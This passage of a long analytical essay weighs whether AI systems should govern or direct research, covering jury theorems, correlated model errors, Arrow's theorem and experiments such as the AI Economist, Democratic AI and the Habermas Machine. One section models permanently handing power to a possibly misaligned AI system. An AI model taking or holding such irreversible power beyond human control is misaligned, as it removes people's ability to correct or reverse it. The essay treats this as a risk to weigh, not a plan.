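| Self-determination and consent | Not met: a prediction replaces the choice | Met as long as owners pay attention and can leave the system |

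Personal delegates are less open to these objections because citizens keep their votes and lend them out one at a time. Lavi worries most about how a country would adopt such a system. Someone powerful would have to build it and then give up power to it, and people who seek power seldom do that. Lavi answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the idea will certainly never happen if nobody develops it but has at least a small chance if somebody does. The possible harm from a failed attempt weakens this wager. A government that built the system and then refused to step aside would hold a file on every citizen's political opinions and control the software that cast their votes.

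## What formal models say about one expert against many voters

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group of mediocre judges decides better than one good judge. His jury theorem applies to a choice between a correct and an incorrect option. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, above 50 percent, of choosing correctly, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (leaving aside even numbers, which allow ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

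Suppose a country votes on whether a fuel tax would cut emissions by a tenth within five years, and each voter is independently right 55 percent of the time. In a group of three voters, all three are right 16.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 40.8 percent of the time, so the majority is right about 57 percent of the time, hardly better than one voter. But a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 percent. An AI system that was right 95 percent of the time would be more accurate than the majority of 101 voters but less accurate than the majority of 1,001. It would take about 270 voters to match the system.

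The AI system's skill would still be worth using. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that when independent judges differ in ability, the most accurate method weights each vote in proportion to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's chance of being right. By that rule the AI system should have about 15 times the weight of an ordinary voter. That would be as unequal as any voting scheme epistocrats have proposed, but in a country of millions it would fall far short of letting the AI system decide alone.

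### Voters who make the same mistakes

Real electorates do not meet the theorem's requirement that voters judge independently. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but they still watch the same news and rely on the same official forecasts, so one bad forecast can mislead thousands of them at once. Suppose that half the time all voters follow a single shared signal that is right 55 percent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently, each with the same 55 percent accuracy. The majority of 1,001 voters is then right 0.5 × 99.9 + 0.5 × 55, or about 77 percent of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 77.5 percent.

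Another version of the theorem lets questions differ in difficulty. Each voter might be right 60 percent of the time on three-quarters of all questions, but only 40 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, where the evidence is misleading. The average is still 55 percent. But a very large electorate gets nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the others wrong, so it is right about 75 percent of the time.

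| Voters | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 55% of the time | 84% | 99.9% |
| Half the time all follow one signal that is right 55% of the time | 70% | 77% |
| Each right 60% of the time on most questions, 40% on the misleading quarter | 74% | 75% |
| Independent, each right 45% of the time | 16% | Less than 0.1% |

If voters are each right less than half the time, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that the public shares systematic errors about economics, such as undervaluing foreign trade. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who defends democracy for its results, accepts in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that majority rule would amplify such errors and could do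 worse than one citizen chosen at random. She thinks this is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent. That may be too optimistic for questions on which few people have any reason to study the evidence.

Letting many copies of an AI system vote does not solve the problem, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, calculates how many independent voters a group is worth. For three voters the formula is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so the group is worth three independent voters if ρ is 0 and one if ρ is 1. Models from different companies are only a little better than copies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

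In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

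Agreement among AI systems can be misleading. Suppose five advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If they are independent, the chance that they are right is 98.6 percent, according to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). If they are exact copies, the chance is still 70 percent.

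People's errors are correlated too, though less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A group of *n* people whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent voters, so at a correlation of 0.1, a million people are equivalent to about ten. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of a group that small is right about 62 percent of the time. Voters may differ from forecasters, but a modest correlation removes most of the advantage of a large group. The theorem gives no general reason to prefer either an electorate or a very accurate AI system until someone has measured how strongly voters' errors are correlated.

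### Whether diversity beats ability

Landemore relies less on numbers than on *cognitive diversity*, meaning differences in how people see a problem and look for solutions. She argues that including more people brings in more of these differences, and that a democracy can therefore outdo any small group of experts. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts that the defendant is guilty and the others gradually find flaws in the evidence. The film illustrates the value of discussion rather than majority voting, since the first vote is eleven to one for conviction.

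The formal support for her argument comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Their theorem assumes that all the problem solvers agree on which solutions are better and never make a solution worse. It also assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, but that whenever a solution isn't the best, someone can improve it.

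Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that applies equally well to a draft law. Suppose the law has four possible versions, A, B, C and D, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Anna can turn A into B and C into D. Ben can only turn B into C, and Clara can only turn A into B. If they start from each version equally often, Anna ends with an average of 0.75 and the other two with 0.69 each. Starting from A, even a committee of a million Annas gets stuck at B. If Ben joins Anna, he can turn B into C, and she can then turn C into D.

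In this example, a group without the best solver can have a higher average score than that solver, although Romaniega states that such a group cannot beat the best solver. Ben and Clara together average 0.81 and always reach at least C, but they never reach D unless they start there. The example therefore supports diversity more than Romaniega allows.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because they had not ruled out ties between solutions. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial, because it assumes that each solver sometimes fails and that the whole group never gets stuck, then concludes that the group does better. It also compares a random group with many clones of the best solver, whereas real experts are not identical and would not all do the same part of a task. *Diversity,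 Ability, and Democracy* calls her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. But she was right about the ties, and the theorem cannot show that a parliament will never get stuck, because it assumes this about the group from the start.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which is better evidence. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Simulated agents looked for the highest point they could reach on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Every agent had three step lengths to try, and when one agent got stuck, the next took over. Nine random agents reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine agents that did best alone, and the random group did better in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs.

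But because the heights were random, an agent who did well on one ring had no particular advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues conclude that the "best" agents were lucky rather than expert. When they made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

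Tax policy is probably closer to the smoother rings, which favours a skilled AI system, because someone who forecast last year's revenue well is more likely to do so again this year. Thompson's objection to clones also has less force against software, which people can copy, though copies of an AI system could divide up the work instead of all doing the same part. Diversity is a reason to include people only while they can see improvements that the system misses. If Anna learned to turn B into C as well, she would no longer need Ben. People are most likely to keep that advantage on matters such as how a new form or benefit rule affects their own lives, but they could contribute this knowledge as advisers without making the final decision.

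### Whether a computer could replace the market

Economists have argued for a century about whether one planner could use knowledge that is spread among millions of people. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the dispute to Vienna after the First World War, where Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown that a state could run a complex economy, perhaps without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that if the state owned all the factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. Without those prices, he argued, planners could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel and labour it used.

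Other economists had described the right prices as the solution to a large set of equations, one or more for every good. Suppose at a price of *p*, factories want to buy 120 − 10*p* tonnes of steel a day and mills are willing to make 20*p* tonnes. The two amounts match at a price of 4, when both are 80 tonnes. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations at once. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that planners could find the prices by trial and error. At a price of 3, factories want 90 tonnes but mills make only 60, so the planners raise the price, and at 5, mills make more than factories want, so the planners lower it.

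In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange gave a shorter answer: "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second and that the market was an old-fashioned computing device. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts of consumer demand against actual purchases.

Computers are now far faster, and Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, reports that modern supporters of planning blame past failures largely on a lack of computing power. More power helps to solve the equations, but someone still has to supply the 120, the 10 and the 20. Those numbers depend partly on knowledge that people have never written down, such as a foreman's sense of how hard to run a furnace. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge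 in Society*, argue that AI can record such knowledge and process much more of it, which makes it more efficient to move decisions from local managers to headquarters. They predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Their argument weakens Hayek's case considerably, but a firm's headquarters still buys and sells at market prices, which a planner of the whole economy would not have.

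People may also have reasons to give false figures. If factory managers who want spare steel exaggerate their demand to 150 − 10*p*, the computer will correctly calculate a price of 5 and tell the mills to make 100 tonnes, a quarter more than the factories need. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists truthful reporting, surveillance and the gaming of targets among the problems that AI planning would face. An AI system could catch many lies by comparing managers' reports with electricity use or satellite pictures, but that would mean watching people more closely.

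Some knowledge does not exist until people choose. A family may not know how much it values a larger flat until it has to give up a car to pay for one, and there is no demand to record for a product that does not exist yet. Lange observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), say that Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, adds that abolishing the market would also abolish entrepreneurs, whose initiative he thinks no AI could recreate.

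Martinelli's claim is vulnerable because an AI system might well invent products and guess which would sell. It could test its guesses by offering the products in shops at different prices and seeing what people bought. But it would then be relying on a market, or something very like one, to produce the information it needed.

The calculation debate therefore gives a stronger reason to keep markets than to keep parliaments. An AI government could set taxes, leave prices alone and avoid most of Hayek's objections. Elections also carry far less information than prices, since each citizen makes only one choice every few years. But the debate still bears on who holds power, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

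### How sure people should be before an irreversible step

Suppose that permanently delegating decisions to an AI system, compared with keeping people in charge, brings a gain of *G* if the system is aligned and a loss of *L* if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the system is aligned, the expected result is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

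These numbers are only illustrative. If an aligned system would bring a gain of 10 and a misaligned one a loss of 90, people should delegate only when they are more than 90 percent sure that the system is aligned. If they could reverse a bad delegation with a total loss of only 5, the threshold would fall to 5/15, or 33 percent. This assumes that they would notice the problem and that the reversal would work. If it worked only four times in five, the expected loss from a misaligned system would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 90 = 22, and the threshold would rise to 69 percent, so a slightly unreliable way to reverse the delegation is much less useful than a perfect one.

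The threshold also depends on how dangerous human government is. Suppose that keeping people in charge carries an expected loss of 20, perhaps from the risk of nuclear war, and that the gain of 10 and the loss of 90 are relative to a world without that risk. The threshold for a permanent delegation then falls from 90 to 70 percent. If Kokotajlo's 15 percent risk of catastrophe under the *AI 2040* plan came entirely from misaligned AI, *p* would be 85 percent, which would justify delegation at the 70 percent threshold but not at the 90 percent one.

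Even when *p* is above the threshold, waiting can be better than delegating at once. At a *p* of 92 percent, delegating now has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2. If a few years of testing would reduce the gain from 10 to 9 but catch half of all misaligned systems without rejecting any aligned ones, waiting would have an expected value of 0.92 × 9 − 0.04 × 90, or about 4.7. Delay is worth less if the dangers of human rule are large and immediate, or if tests reveal little, and it is uncertain how well anyone can verify that a system is aligned.

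People will also disagree about the gain and the loss. A patient with an incurable illness might put the gain from a superintelligent government at 90, while a healthy neighbour puts it at 10. If both put the loss at 90, the patient's threshold is 50 percent and the neighbour's is 90. At a *p* of 70 percent, the patient would vote to delegate and the neighbour would vote against, though neither would be making a mistake.

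### Conflicting preferences and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's theorem leaves out disagreements about what people want, because it assumes that one option is correct regardless. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind all such results. The assumption is harmless when the question is whether a tax will raise a given sum. But whether to spend the money on hospitals or schools also depends on values, and philosophers disagree about whether values can be correct. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* avoids a similar question by taking the planners' targets as given: "We do not concern ourselves with how these plan requirements are arrived at."

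Even a very intelligent machine may not be able to combine everyone's preferences fairly, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three citizens rank the possible aims of a tax reform. The first puts growth first, then equality, then simplicity. The second puts equality first, then simplicity, then growth. The third puts simplicity first, then growth, then equality. Two of the three prefer growth to equality, two prefer equality to simplicity, and two prefer simplicity to growth. Whichever aim the government chooses, a majority would prefer another one.

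In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
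- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on any third option.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The condition about third options is the least obvious. In the earlier example of seven voters, first choices favoured A, while a points system favoured B by nine to eight. If C, which came last on points, drops out, A beats B by four votes to three, so removing an option that had no chance of winning changes the winner.

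Because Arrow's result is a mathematical proof, no future AI system or electoral reform can provide a method that meets all four conditions. An AI ruler that ignored citizens' rankings could easily be consistent, but it might choose something that every citizen liked less than an available alternative.

There are ways around Arrow's theorem, but each has a drawback. If everyone judges tax rates along a single line from low to high and prefers rates closer to their own favourite, majority voting gives a consistent answer, but many political questions have more than one dimension. Another way is to count the strength of people's preferences, since Arrow's conditions use only their order. An AI system might estimate that a reform would give two citizens a benefit of 1 each and a third citizen a loss of 3. The total is negative, which counts against the reform, although a majority would vote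 for it. If the third citizen were a billionaire and the other two were poor, many people would want to give the poor citizens' gains more weight. How much more is a moral and political choice that better estimates would not settle.

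## How AI has performed in policy experiments and in science

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs a score to maximize, so anyone who trains one to make policy must first decide what counts as a good result. Researchers did this in different ways in three well-known experiments from the early 2020s. In one they wrote a definition of welfare, in another they asked players to vote, and in the third they asked people how much they agreed with a text. AI has since achieved far more in mathematics, where people rarely disagree about which answers are correct.

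### Taxes in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist* (2021; journal version 2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small simulated world in which an AI system set the income tax. Four or ten simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins, and some earn more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the AI planner sets a rate for every income bracket, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner and the workers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and shifts towards those that raise its score. A worker's score rises with after-tax income and falls with labour.

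The researchers chose how the planner was scored. In one version, its score was total output multiplied by equality. If equality runs from 0 to 1, an economy with an output of 100 and an equality of 0.6 scores 60. The planner would score higher, at 64, with a poorer but more equal economy that had an output of 80 and an equality of 0.8. In another version, the score was an average of the workers' well-being that gave more weight to those on low incomes.

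The researchers mainly compared the planner with a tax formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula, which suggests the method is sound. In the larger world with four workers, the planner beat the formula by about 12 percent on output multiplied by equality and 8 percent on weighted well-being. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 percent. The researchers used the settings that suited the formula best, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

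The planner's tax schedule was odd. In the four-worker world, it put the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulation is too complex for anyone to explain such schedules intuitively. A minister who proposed one would therefore struggle to tell middle earners why they faced the highest rates.

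The ranking of taxes designed by people also depended on the choice of score. The Saez tax always scored higher than a simplified American federal tax on weighted well-being, but often scored lower on output times equality. Someone had to decide what taxes were for before the simulation could show which was better.

The workers learned to cut their tax bills by moving income from one year to another, and the planner still did better than the alternatives. But the workers could not emigrate, work for cash or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the measure of welfare and on people acting only in ways the simulation includes. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep mechanism design* that the results of all such research are only as valid as the simulated economy is realistic.

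Later researchers replaced the simple workers with language models, which can play people with different jobs and opinions. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the simulated citizens vote periodically on which planner to keep, and these elections made long-run results more stable. This suggests that an AI planner might govern better if people could dismiss it, provided that language models behave like real citizens.

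Simulated agents may not behave like real people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) used 100 language-model agents to simulate Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The researchers gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each. About two weeks later, those agents had spent only 3 to 4 percent of the money, whereas real households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. When the researchers raised tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages hardly moved and only about 0.3 percent of menu prices changed. Switching to a different language model altered every outcome they measured. A planner that learned from these agents would rate cash handouts in a recession as nearly useless, and it might rate them differently if the agents ran on another model.

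### A rule that players voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022) wanted to avoid choosing a definition of fairness themselves, so in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* they trained a system to design a rule that people would vote for. In each round of their four-player game, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

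Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poor players have 2 coins each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three traditional rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

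If the fund is divided equally, everyone is tempted to contribute nothing and live off the others. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute preserves the original inequality. If payment instead depends on the fraction of their coins that players contribute, the rich player who puts in 5 of their 10 coins ends up with 7.5, but would have kept all 10 by contributing nothing. Rich players therefore tend to hold back, and the fund shrinks. The AI system arrived at a rule close to this last one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

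The system had learned from simulated players that imitated records of real play. The researchers then tested its rule on new groups of people. Each group played ten rounds under the AI rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final set of rounds for real money. The AI rule won 66 percent of votes against equal shares, 61 percent against payment by coins and 54.5 percent against payment by fraction, though it had no reliable advantage over payment by fraction when players' wealth was most unequal. It also won 63 percent against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won.

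The players judged the result, but the researchers chose a majority vote as the test. In most versions of the game, three of the four players are poor, so a majority stands to gain from greater equality. In a country where most people are comfortable, a system trained the same way might learn to neglect the poor.

The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When wealth was unequal, this rule gave most of the fund to the poor majority. Rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57 percent of voters preferred the original AI rule. This is good evidence that an AI system can find a compromise that its subjects like, as long as it learns how they actually behave. Koster and colleagues nevertheless deny that their work supports "AI government" and want elected people to implement policies.

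### Writing statements that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI system for finding common ground in a discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote down an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the most promising drafts and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for them to rank again.

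The researchers made agreement the goal and measured it by participants' ratings and rankings. To compare the machine with people, they made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offered a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. This modest lead was over amateurs, so it is weak evidence of how the machine would do against a professional mediator.

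Its effect on opinions matters more for politics. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question. This gap grew by about eight percentage points after AI mediation, and in one set of groups the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change among people who only read one another's opinions. But opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain more of the effect than the AI does.

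In an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts, though studies of AI persuasion show that a system designed to change minds can do so. The revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group. The machine does not check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may receive a well-written statement of it.

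Critics have mostly attacked the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to reason together. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data and the method of combining rankings contain political choices too. The objection to consensus is strong for a parliament, where an opposition should not agree to every joint statement, but weaker for a committee that has to produce one text. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up, partly answers the objection by suggesting that the same method could produce statements listing a group's disagreements, as an agenda for a later debate or vote.

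Other successors require less from participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people who use an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but it removes the stage where people changed their minds. The representatives might reach a compromise that the people they represent would reject, having heard none of the arguments.

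### Language models as voters and advisers

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested whether language models can predict people's policy preferences, as an AI representative would need to. It used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Six language models, trained on some of these choices, predicted the others. They were more accurate than a rule which assumed that left-wing volunteers always preferred Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers Bolsonaro's. This gives some support to Lavi's idea of a personal AI delegate, since the models predicted opinions that cut across party lines. But a delegate would need to be much more accurate than that rule before its owner could safely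 stop checking its decisions.

Predicting the result for a whole electorate seems easier than predicting individual votes, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) found that some models, given the social profiles of Czech voters, predicted the 2021 election result about as accurately as late opinion polls. But if a model was trained after an election, its training data may include the result, so forecasting a future election would be a better test.

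Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found that AI models can be accurate on average and still make large errors. They gave two models the profiles of real American voters from three presidential elections, including each voter's age, education and ideology. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85 percent of 5,141 votes correctly, but its estimate of the Democratic share was off by 3.1 points. An error of that size changes the gap between two candidates by 6.2 points, which is more than the popular-vote margin in every American presidential election since 2000 except 2008.

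The model's errors were much larger for some groups. It put men's support for the Democrats 10.6 points too low and made the gap between men and women about three times as wide as it really was. Rerunning the model did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of voters. When the model was told to represent racial groups fairly, its error for Native Americans rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though that group had only 89 members. Withholding a voter's gender cut the largest error between the sexes by 42 percent, but withholding race increased the error, putting the estimate of Black voters' support for the Democrats 18.5 points too low.

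No general rule about leaving out sensitive information would have produced the fairest result. The researchers could tell what worked only because they could compare the predictions with real votes, which a government that had replaced elections with predictions would no longer have.

Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a delegate, and one who uses independent judgement about what is good for voters a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four language models vote in both roles for 100 invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how much a yes or no vote would benefit the person in the short and long term, and chose the one with the larger total benefit.

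In one version, the model gives each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. Suppose a carbon tax scores 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and having no tax scores 50 throughout. If every period counts equally, the tax wins by 340 to 300. If each period counts half as much as the one before, having no tax wins by about 98 to 80. The scores are the same in both cases, so the vote depends on how much weight someone chose to give the future.

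When the trustees gave more weight to the long term, their votes moved towards expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and carbon emissions. On contested subjects, they moved towards the models' default positions. Support for more immigration, for example, was 59 percent among the delegates and 92 percent among the trustees. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which better-informed votes come with more bias. But every model's default positions already matched expert opinion where experts agree, so both shifts could occur because a model asked to judge what is good for people tends to recommend its default position.

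Advice on individual cases has a mixed record. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked language models to decide which homeless people should get help first. The models' rankings were inconsistent and were almost uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with official scoring systems. Official scores are an imperfect guide to need, and newer models may do better. But a person whose place in the queue changes each time an official runs the program has a fair complaint, however accurate the official scores are.

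Written policy advice is even harder to judge. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) compared recommendations by language models with those in official reports. The models' recommendations scored low on measures of shared wording, but language models acting as judges rated them well, though such judges may favour text like their own. Simulated worlds allow cleaner scoring, but *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict events in a simulated world, warns that a high score does not validate policy advice for human societies.

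### The case for AI as research director

In November 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI systems "will be the PIs, will be the leaders" of research. A PI, or principal investigator, is the senior scientist who runs a laboratory. Mills reports that Amodei expected them to give orders to people and to other AI systems, reversing the usual arrangement between professors and graduate students. Amodei has also said that AI should oversee research.

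The argument for putting AI in charge of research can be set out in three steps:

1. AI systems increasingly solve problems that defeat the best human researchers.
2. Research advances fastest when those who understand a subject best decide what to try next.
3. So AI systems should direct research.

By November 2026, results in mathematics strongly supported the first step. Mills mentions a breakthrough by Anthropic on a "Holy Grail" problem and writes that advances in mathematics and reasoning had convinced people in the industry that superintelligence was imminent.

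Such successes are weaker evidence about who should decide what to try next. Solving a problem mathematicians have long wanted solved takes great skill at finding answers, but people had already decided that the problem mattered.

If AI makes ideas easier to generate while experiments remain expensive, choosing which ideas to test will become a larger part of research. That would make a good research director, human or AI, more valuable.

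### Why a proof is easier to trust than a budget

People can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A sceptic needs to trust the kernel and confirm that the theorem as written matches what mathematicians meant. The proof would be valid even if the AI were dishonest or had found it by a method nobody understands.

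No program can check that a budget is right in the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a mathematical proof. A legislature could write down some conditions, such as raising a fixed sum without increasing taxes on the poorest fifth of households, and an AI system could prove that a tax schedule met them for a given table of incomes. This would catch some errors that finance ministries make now. But the proof would not show that people would keep earning those incomes once the tax changed, or that the legislature had chosen the right conditions.

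AI advice about war is harder to check, because nobody can fight the same war twice. If an AI system advised an attack and the enemy surrendered, its supporters would say it had saved lives, and its critics would say the enemy had been about to negotiate. Both sides might be sincere, and no later observation would show which was right.

Much of science cannot be checked as conclusively as a mathematical proof, but researchers can run trials. Ministries can also run trials of some services, such as vaccination reminders, though not of a war. AI's record in science is therefore a better guide to how it would perform on such services than on constitutional reform or foreign policy.

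How easily answers can be checked also affects what AI systems learn. A company can train a model on millions of mathematical problems because a program can mark the answers, but diplomacy has no such supply of marked answers. A system may therefore be far better at mathematics than at negotiating a treaty. Reasoning skills probably carry over between subjects to some extent, as supporters of delegation can reply, but nobody can tell how far without testing each skill separately.

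### Who should choose the questions

The ability to answer every question correctly would not by itself enable an AI system to judge which questions are worth answering. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that nobody should direct research from the centre. He compared scientists to people working together on a giant jigsaw puzzle. They make the fastest progress if everyone can see the whole table, because each person can use the pieces others have fitted to decide what to try next. If one director gave all the orders, the group would achieve no more than that director could think of.

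Polanyi also distrusted attempts to steer science towards useful results. He recalled that on a radio programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked to name a practical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded within months.

An AI director would weaken part of this argument, because limiting research to the director's ideas is a smaller loss if the director can generate more ideas than everyone else combined. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so they might all rate a promising line of research as hopeless, and nobody would pursue it. That is a good reason to keep some stubborn people in research, even if they are usually wrong.

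Polanyi left the choice of problems to scientists, who judge one another's work. Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher, thought this gave the public too small a role. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he argued that there is no single list of the most important truths, because a truth's significance depends partly on what people need and care about. He called science *well ordered* if its priorities match those that representatives of different points of view would choose after careful discussion. They would first learn what research might achieve, then listen to one another's needs and revise their own wishes. Experts would estimate the chances of success. Kitcher did not want research grants decided by a simple public vote, which he called vulgar democracy.

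Suppose a fund can pay for one of two projects. A malaria project has a 10 percent chance of saving 50,000 lives, and a dementia project has a 40 percent chance of giving a million people one more year of clear memory. The expected results are 5,000 lives saved and 400,000 years of clear memory. An AI system might improve all four estimates, and might even suggest a third project better than both. But it could not determine through research how many years of memory are worth one life. Kitcher would leave that comparison to the informed representatives.

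His theory does not rule out an AI research director, however. Under the theory, research priorities should match the outcome of an ideal discussion, and an AI system might predict that outcome better than a committee of professors. The prediction would have the same problem as other attempts to infer what people want, since nobody would have held the discussion. But no country holds such a discussion now. Companies, armies and funding agencies set most research priorities, and diseases of the poor have long received less money than the suffering they cause would justify. An AI system could improve on present practice just by pointing out such gaps and leaving the decision to people.

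In daily research, choosing questions is also hard to separate from answering them. A scientist who wants to know why a cell dies must choose among hundreds of smaller questions about proteins and genes. Letting an AI system make those choices looks much like hiring a capable laboratory manager, and the funder can end the project at any time. Deciding whether to study a dangerous virus at all is different, because people outside the laboratory bear the risk. Amodei's prediction could come true for the daily management of research without settling who should decide whether to do such dangerous work.

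### From experiments to government

The policy experiments were short and their subjects had little at stake. Players in the Democratic AI game spent about half an hour on it and earned up to £8. The online assembly met for three one-hour sessions. No system had to deal with organised opposition or with officials who wanted it to fail, the conditions under which Cybersyn and the Soviet network ran into trouble.

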